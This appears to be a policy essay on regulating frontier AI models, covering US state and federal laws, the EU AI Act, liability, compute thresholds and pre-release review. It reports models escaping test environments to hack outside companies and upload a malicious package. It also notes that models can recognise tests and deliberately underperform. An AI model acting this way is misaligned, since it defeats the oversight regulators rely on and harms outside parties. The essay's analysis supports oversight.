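A developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release, covering its risk assessments and any outside testing. Large developers send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

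New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban and adopted California's approach. Illinois then copied both states and added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

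| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

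An early draft of California's SB 53 required audits from 2030, which would have given an auditing industry time to develop, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. Fortune (2025) reported that experts including Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the penalties were weak. A prosecutor might find several violations in one launch, but even ten fines would cost a leading developer very little.

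The laws have wide reach. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer can't easily publish a framework for Illinois and ignore it in Texas.

### SB 53's first year

Singer and colleagues published their Carnegie report in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. They note that in that time models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They still call the law "a critical first step", but want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Few people know this subject, and they move between the companies and the state. By publication, one of the writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California emergency office that receives the incident reports,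 and an adviser to the report had joined OpenAI.

The most worrying gap is in incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, so they may not cover a model that breaks out of a test and into another company's network. Newsom seems to have seen the problem. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed in September, asked for a wider definition that would cover the recent incidents. The order also mentions AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months", and no disclosure law can make a company report something it hasn't noticed.

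Outsiders can't yet judge how well the reporting works, since the state's first anonymized summaries aren't due until 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

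### California's November recommendations

The same September order asked state agencies to consider placing auditors inside the AI labs, having outsiders verify the companies' frameworks, and requiring a "kill switch". Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the resulting 85-page report. The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

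*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, recommended "trust but verify". The new plan is a big change, because companies would no longer write their own minimum standards and the state would have the power that SB 53 left out. It still wouldn't require approval before release, since the shutdown order is for emergencies, but supporters of disclosure alone can no longer say that California's government agrees with them.

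None of it is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that on December 1 Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills and he would issue another order so agencies could start preparing. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "real shutdown authority". The auditors will take longer, since California has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for certifying independent verification organizations.

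### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan tried to make the state model national in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 4, 2026. The draft included no emergency orders, unlike the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it.

It kept the published frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Its main addition was a licensing system for auditors. Within a year, large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI, and they would undergo an audit every six months after that. CAISI could demand extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model.

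These auditors would check whether a company obeys the rules, as auditors in Illinois do. They would also assess whether the company's framework was good enough to achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe, according to the summary from Representative Trahan's office, so a company couldn't satisfy them just by following a weak framework.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the attorney general. Federal and state attorneys general could seek fines of up to $1 million a day, and injunctions for breaches of the transparency rules. A judge might therefore stop a release that broke the company's own framework. But the government would have to show a breach of the act, and a company that had completed the required paperwork might be able to release a dangerous model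 without committing one.

The audit rules would also expire after three years. With the first audit due at the end of year one, a developer would face about five regular audits before then. During those years, the draft would override state laws on model development, including the three described above. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called that a "generational mistake", while the trade group NetChoice complained about an "aggressive auditing regime", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

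### OpenAI's plan for tests that can't block a model

Two days before that draft appeared, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its plan for CAISI to test models without being able to block them. Like the draft, it uses the state template and yearly audits. Testing would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and would cover the model together with its safeguards. CAISI would recommend fixes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

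This would improve on the voluntary system in at least one way, since Heron's imaginary maker could no longer skip the test or keep the result secret. Khan describes the arrangement as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She thinks it could work for most risks but considers it weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

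The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. That gives companies a commercial reason to cooperate, but the rule as written would not cover Heron, which has been evaluated. Congress could easily fix this by barring agencies from buying a model with an unresolved adverse finding, which would put real money at stake without restricting any private customer.

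OpenAI has an obvious interest in tests that can't stop its products. In July its global affairs chief praised the three state laws as a common baseline (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). By October, after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI was also asking for government intervention to help "pace" frontier development (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). It promised detailed proposals later, so its opposition to a veto may not be permanent.

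### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

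A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model, generally by the time it goes on sale, and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

No European official has to approve a release, but since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting it. If the developer promises adequate fixes, the Commission can make those promises binding. For a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one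 violation.

The European system is therefore closer to a veto than the state laws are, though the veto comes after launch. It works much better for models that run on the developer's servers than for models with published weights. Four months is too short to tell how willing the Commission will be to use this power against a popular American product.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without passing a law. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed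 with President Trump on September 29.

The auditors should therefore have contracts a month before the minimum standards exist. Illinois, by comparison, gave companies almost 18 months to prepare for its audits. The quick schedule could still be useful because it would show, before any statute takes effect, whether there are enough qualified auditors.

A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. But the accord itself creates no penalty, and a company could leave it after a disagreement with the White House or a change of president.

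### Making a bad result expensive

Liability could make up for some of what these systems lack. In an ordinary American negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

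*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose stronger safeguards and a month's delay would cost Heron's maker $40 million. If the safeguards would remove a 0.5% chance of an attack causing $20 billion in damage, they are worth $100 million, and a company that skips them is negligent. Nobody can estimate that probability so precisely. But without a test, the company could argue that it had no reason to expect any danger. That argument would be very hard to make if the company had received a government report on the test.

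Juries can also punish a company for ignoring a known danger. In the 1970s Ford sold the Pinto without cheap changes that would have made it safer, even though its own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions. A California jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut that to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981. A developer that reads a bad test report and launches anyway would be in a similar position, though the reduction suggests that courts may limit how much it has to pay.

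An AI case would be harder to win. The Pinto's victims could point to the fuel tank, but the victims of a pathogen would have to show that the attacker used Heron and that Heron's help mattered. The company would blame the attacker, and it might not have enough money to pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

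A statute could deal with some of this. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" but doesn't set the standard of care, decide who may sue, or say whether following the rules protects a company in court. Congress could require courts to presume negligence, unless the developer proves otherwise, when a developer launches despite an adverse finding and the predicted kind of harm follows. Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes allowing punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, while the company can still pay.

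Compulsory insurance may be the most promising addition, because it would make the company pay before the launch. An insurer would read CAISI's report on Heron and raise the premium or refuse cover until the company fixed the model. But if no insurer would cover Heron, the company couldn't launch it, and private insurers would have the veto that supporters of disclosure wanted to deny the government.

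### When the developer launches anyway

Suppose CAISI has published its finding about Heron and the pathogen, and the company announces that it disagrees and will launch on Monday.

Publicity may not change Heron's mind. A bad crash rating hurts car sales because buyers fear for their own lives. Heron's customers want help with code, and the danger falls mostly on strangers, so customers can believe the report and still subscribe. The report could even attract the few people who want help with a pathogen. Investors might worry about lawsuits, but they also want revenue. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts the argument that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns.

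Audits would come too late. An Illinois auditor might visit ten months after a model's launch, and would check whether the company had followed its own framework.

If the company had promised in its framework not to release a model like Heron, the launch would be illegal in all three states once their laws are in force. But the state laws let the company change its framework and give it 30 days to publish a material change, so it could loosen the framework the day before the launch and explain the change a few weeks later. This would cause the company some embarrassment, but it would not be fined if the change was genuine.

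Supporters can reply that this is exaggerated, since Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic, so its delay is weak evidence of what companies would do if the government really had no power to stop them.

Disclosure and liability are probably enough for harms that a company can correct after launch and pay for, but they are a poor defense against a pandemic or the publication of dangerous weights, where one company's wrong decision can't be undone. The EU and California's recommendations partly address this by adding orders that can be issued after release.

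Legislators who refuse to go that far could at least stop companies from loosening their rules at the last minute. They could require that any change weakening a framework take effect only after 90 days, and never for a model already under test. Heron's maker would then have to keep the promise it made before it saw the result, or openly break the law. For this to work, the fine would need to be much larger than $1 million. Companies would also respond by promising less from the start, so someone other than the company would have to set the minimum, as California now proposes.

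## Which models and which uses should trigger review

Developers publish thousands of AI models, too many for any government to examine, and most can do little harm. A law requiring pre-release testing therefore needs a rule for identifying the few dangerous ones. It must also specify which steps require a review first, since a developer can use a model itself, sell access to it, alter it or publish its weights.

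### Counting the computation

Most laws and bills pick out models by training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, as do the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Anthropic's draft bill used the European figure, and David Sacks complained that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

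Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

In the formula *C* ≈ 6*PD*, *C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (also called weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word-pieces, in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the European threshold but only about a third of the American one.

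An outsider can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, kept 40% busy, would take about 52 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A company that reported that total but ran the chips on the same model for six months would need to explain the difference. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, though, so a developer near the European threshold of 10^25 could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25.

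### Ways to stay under the line

A compute threshold works only as long as more training compute makes models more capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much several techniques weaken that link.

Developers can fine-tune a finished model by training it further on selected examples. One analysis found a measurable improvement, of about 2%, once fine-tuning used 14.4% of the original training compute, and recommended counting fine-tuning above 15%. California's SB 53 goes further and counts all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That stops a developer from splitting up its training to avoid the law. But a model launched at 9 × 10^25 operations that later gets another 2 × 10^25 will cross the law's threshold of 10^26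 when customers already have it.

Distillation, which trains a new model on an older model's answers, is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for it reducing the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. At that rate, someone could reproduce the abilities of the 400-billion-parameter model with 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. The EU guidelines count the computation used to produce private training data, but not the computation used to train the older model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

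A user can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question or try many answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26. That would be too expensive for a popular chatbot, but someone who wants a single answer about a pathogen could afford it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU and in President Biden's revoked 2023 order don't mention this kind of computation.

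*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model as old as GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference computation. It also suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24 operations, for models trained to use long computation well. Developers now train most leading language models that way, so the lower threshold would soon become the main one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses another option, which is to make cloud companies report very heavy use of a model. The companies would have to learn something about what their customers were computing, which is much more intrusive than asking a developer about one training run.

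### Who can change the number

No model had reached 10^26 training operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law meant for a handful of systems would soon cover hundreds, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more harmless models each year and miss more dangerous ones.

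The July FRONTIER Act would let its new regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, according to the summary from Representative Trahan's office. That protects companies from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, but it leaves Congress to bring small, dangerous models under review. California's Department of Technology can't change the definition itself, but it must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definition by January 1, 2027.

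The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new law, and the AI Act directs it to do so when technology requires. It has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

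An American regulator should have the same power to raise or lower the threshold, with public notice before each change. Congress could also make the threshold expire every two years unless the regulator renews it with reasons, so that it can't stay in force through inaction. The regulator may also need to replace the metric itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended creating ways to revise both the metric and its value.

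### Measuring what the model can do

The obvious replacement for counting operations is capability, since people worry about what a model can do. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for capability-based rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senator Warner's July bill and the executive order's classified cyber threshold are also based on capability.

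Some definitions compare a model with its rivals. Under the EU Act, the test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and reaching the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a system "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best. Such definitions don't go out of date, but they are a poor guide to danger. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen today, a similar model will be just as dangerous in two years, even though it will be far behind the leaders. For catastrophic risks, the law should test for fixed abilities, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a listed weapon.

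A capability trigger is also circular, and Senator Warner's definition has this weakness. If the duty to test depends on an ability that only a test can reveal, nobody has to check whether a model has it. A careless developer could honestly say it knew of no reason to submit its model.

The solution is to screen many models with a simple test, then fully review the few it flags. Ansari describes training compute as a useful first filter that isn't sufficient on its own. The EU already works partly this way. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold can use benchmark results to argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It can't win an exemption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the danger. The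 Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

In an American version, a developer might have to run the screen if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, or if the model learned from one that had needed a full review. The screen could be a short set of automated tests in biology and hacking that takes a day or two. Suppose 100 models go through it in a year and five are dangerous. A sensitive screen might flag all five along with 20 harmless ones, for 25 full reviews. A stricter pass mark might cut that to nine by flagging only five harmless models, but miss one of the dangerous ones. A false alarm delays a developer by a few weeks, whereas nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights. The screen should therefore err toward flagging too many models, within the number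 of full reviews the regulator's staff can handle.

A developer could train its model to score low on the screening test and so avoid a full review, and some models can recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it. Keeping the questions secret would help. The regulator could also fully review a few models picked at random from those the screen didn't flag, which would show how much the screen was missing.

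### Company size

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which counts affiliates' revenue, is easy to check and leaves out university groups and small startups. But revenue is a better indicator of whether a company can afford a review than of whether its model needs one.

AI laboratories can spend heavily before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on the market. If a laboratory like that trained a model above 10^26 operations, California would require a public report on release but not a safety framework. The July FRONTIER Act also counts AI spending, but its "large" tier requires both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory with no customers would stay out of that tier however much it spent. Making either criterion sufficient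 would fix this, with a somewhat higher revenue threshold to keep out ordinary software companies.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Definitions based on capability meet none of these criteria well, which helps explain why legislators keep returning to compute.

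| Trigger | Can the developer apply it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Partly, from chips and time | Distilled models and heavy computation per answer |
| Measured capability | Only as a forecast | Yes, if they can test the model | Abilities that nobody has tested for |
| Company size | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Rich laboratories with few customers, and small companies with dangerous models |

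The measures work best together. Regulators can use compute and a model's ancestry to decide which models to screen, and capability to decide which ones need the full review. Company size is useful for setting fees and continuing duties such as yearly audits, but no company should be excused from having a dangerous model tested because of its size.

### Updates and modified models

A model's first release is the simplest event to regulate because everyone can see it. But developers keep updating their models, and a rule that covered only the first version would let a company get a weak model approved and then improve it without another review. SB 53 requires a new report for any "substantially modified" frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. The July FRONTIER Act would give its regulator 180 days to define what counts as such a change.

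The EU guidelines also apply a training-compute threshold to modifications. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level. If the original developer modifies the model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, but the developer must still assess its risks.

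A threshold of one third is far too high to catch the changes that matter most to a release gate. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Connecting a model to new software tools can make it much more dangerous without any further training. A regulator should judge a change by its effect, and treat it as substantial if it raises the model's score on tests of a dangerous ability, removes a safeguard that the first review relied on, or gives the model an important new kind of access. The developer could repeat the automated screen for each major update and release it at once if the results had not changed much.

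Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. If a release gate worked the same way, a clearance would list the conditions it depended on. A developer that later removed a biological classifier on that list would need a new review.

### Publishing the weights

Users can remove many safeguards once a developer publishes a model's weights. They can run the model without the classifier that screened their requests, and train it to stop refusing them. Approval to run a model on the company's servers therefore doesn't show that its weights are safe to publish.

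The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts open-source release as deployment, and the EU gives no open-source exemption to models with systemic risk. Neither rule makes publishing a model's weights a separate trigger for review. A law should, even if the model has already been on sale for months. Testers would examine the model without its outer safeguards and after a serious attempt to retrain it for harm, because anyone who downloaded it could run it without those safeguards and retrain it.

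### Use inside the company and the 2026 test escapes

A model can do damage before it has any customers. In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

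Models from Meta and Google also hacked other companies, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

A review required only at public release would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during tests. This is strong evidence that a law needs to cover some activity inside the company, but weaker evidence for requiring permission before all internal use, since the immediate fault in Anthropic's cases was an internet connection that should not have been there. Mandatory testing could make such accidents more common, because testers often remove safeguards and ask models to attack systems. A testing law should therefore require both company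 and government testers to use a secure test environment and have its isolation checked before the first attack exercise begins.

Existing laws only partly cover internal use. Under the EU guidelines, internal use counts as putting a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A model that only helps its developer do AI research might not qualify. The SAFE AI Act would require testing such a model before internal deployment, whereas the July FRONTIER Act relies mainly on developers' reports and emergency orders.

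Deciding when internal deployment begins is difficult. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and requiring a regulator to clear each one would halt the work. A practical rule would require notice before a large training run, then a screen before the model first gets access to the internet or the company's own code, or before staff outside the development team start using it. Only a model that failed would have to wait, and it could stay in an isolated environment for further tests. Under this rule, the review of Heron, the imaginary model whose engineers used it for weeks before anyone told the government, would have begun before they started using it.

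### Foreign and open-weight models

An American testing requirement can't stop foreign companies from publishing weights abroad, so its value depends partly on how far their models trail American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). These figures are averages over benchmarks, so the gap for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter or longer.

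The law can reach some businesses that use foreign models. Under the EU guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the European market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the developer's duties. Congress could similarly require the first American cloud company that hosts a foreign model to submit it for review. That would cover most ordinary business use, but not a person who downloads the weights and runs them on private hardware. Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling models while they are in use and finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

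Even so, three months is long enough for a domestic pre-release review to be useful. A 45-day review of a new American model would usually finish before a downloadable rival matched it. The government would also learn what anyone might soon be able to download, and software companies and hospitals would have time to prepare.

The gap creates a fairness problem for American developers that publish their models' weights. Ergo, one of these models, is about three months behind Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can already download, so holding Ergo back for a long review might do little except send its users to Kimi. A short review makes sense if testers confirm that the new model adds nothing dangerous to what is already available. They would have to compare specific abilities, because a model that is worse than Kimi overall could still be better at virology.

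Developers could abuse this exception by releasing models that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last one anyone has published. After ten releases, the total increase could be large. To prevent that, the regulator should also compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine and no AI model. If the total increase is serious, the model should get a full review even when the increase over the previous model is small.

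## What the evidence must show and who must prove it

A law that requires models to be reviewed must also specify what findings would justify blocking one. Legislators must decide which harms count, how likely a harm must be to make the risk unacceptable, and how sure an official must be before acting. For example, they might forbid any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of killing over 50 people, and let a regulator block a model only if the regulator is 95% sure it exceeds that limit. Congress could change any of these numbers without changing the others. Most bills give a number for the harm and use adjectives such as "material", "acceptable" and "imminent" for the rest.

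### Which harms count

California's SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures but adds that the harm must be imminent.

| Text | Size of the harm | Must it come from one incident? | Help with weapons that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
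| July FRONTIER Act | The same | Yes | Help that is "not publicly available" with those weapons or with cyber weapons |
| EU AI Act | A "significant impact", with no figure | No | No list in the definition |
| OpenAI's blueprint | "Severe risk", which Khan found undefined | Not stated | Not stated |

Small differences in wording could change the outcome of a case. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, corrects a novice's mistakes at the level of a good undergraduate, that might not be "expert-level" help under California law. It could still count under FRONTIER, because no public website offers that kind of tutoring.

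Both texts exclude information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can defend itself by showing that the information is in a textbook, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it. However, the main clause of FRONTIER, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a company could argue that help from a free chatbot is publicly available. Congress should close that gap, because otherwise each release of a dangerous model would weaken the case against the next one.

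The one-incident rule matters most when many small harms add up. Suppose a model acting on its own steals $100,000 from each of 20,000 small businesses. The losses total $2 billion, but the developer would say these were 20,000 separate incidents, each far too small to count. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June draft of the Great American AI Act had no such rule, and the July FRONTIER Act restored it.

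FRONTIER has a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for acting on one. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of FRONTIER's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. This is sensible because near misses are some of the best evidence a regulator will get.

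### How much risk is too much

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. If *V* is the value of the benefits, and *P* and *L* are again the probability and cost of the harm, the model passes when:

*V* > *P* × *L*

Suppose Heron would bring $30 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible misuse is a pandemic that kills a million people. The US Transportation Department has valued preventing one death at about $13 million, which puts the loss at $13 trillion. Heron passes if the chance of that pandemic is 0.1%, because the expected loss is $13 billion, but fails if the chance is 0.3%, because the expected loss is then $39 billion. Evaluators have no test that can distinguish between those two probabilities.

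Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and they approve harsh cancer drugs on that basis. But a cancer patient gets both the benefit and the side effects, and can refuse the drug. Heron's benefits go to its customers and its maker, while a pandemic would kill people who had never heard of Heron. The FRONTIER test could also allow a popular model to impose more risk on those people than an unpopular one.

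The test also doesn't require developers to take cheap precautions. At a 0.1% chance of a pandemic, Heron would pass even without a $10 million safeguard that would halve that chance, avoiding $6.5 billion in expected losses. A duty to take reasonable care would require the safeguard, because it costs far less than it saves. But a developer could meet that duty by taking every sensible precaution and still release a very dangerous model.

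FRONTIER's benefit test would not decide whether a model can be released. Only verifiers at the very large developers would apply it. If a model failed, the verifier would recommend fixes, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the response. The Commerce Secretary's test for an emergency order doesn't mention benefits.

An absolute limit avoids weighing risk against benefit. American aviation rules require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which Federal Aviation Administration guidance puts at about one in a billion per hour of flight, however profitable the airplane is. Engineers can estimate that probability from the failure rates of parts they have tested. Nobody has failure rates for the steps between a chatbot's answer and an epidemic, so an absolute limit for AI would have to apply to something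 testers can measure. For example, the law could forbid a model that raises novices' chance of producing a workable plan for a listed weapon by more than ten percentage points.

The easiest standard to apply is a comparison between the new model and models already on sale, because testers can run the same questions on both. But this assumes that the older models were safe enough, so the regulator would also need a fixed baseline.

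For biological and chemical weapons, a fixed limit on what the model can do is probably best. Weighing benefits makes more sense for hacking, because the same ability helps attackers find flaws and defenders fix them. It also makes sense when a regulator chooses conditions, for example by letting vetted vaccine researchers use a version of Heron that the public can't.

### The standard of evidence for drugs

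Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, a well-controlled study normally compares the drug with something else, such as a placebo. It assigns patients in a way that limits bias, often at random, and measures a result that the researchers defined in advance.

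The agency has traditionally wanted two such studies, though a 1997 law lets it accept one study plus confirming evidence. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial. Its chance of looking beneficial in two separate trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or one in 1,600.

But "substantial evidence" concerns whether a drug works. For safety, the company must run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and the agency must refuse the drug if the results "do not show" that it is safe. The law puts the burden of proof on the company and doesn't specify any particular test. This safety standard is the more useful precedent for AI, because a reviewer of Heron also wants to know whether something harmful is absent.

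AI has no settled equivalent of the controlled drug trial. Researchers can count deaths in a cancer trial, but in a trial of Heron they have to use a substitute, such as experts' grades for a novice's plan, and nobody knows how well those grades predict a real attack. Researchers also disagree about the comparison group, which could be novices with a search engine or novices with last year's chatbot. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than a terrorist would.

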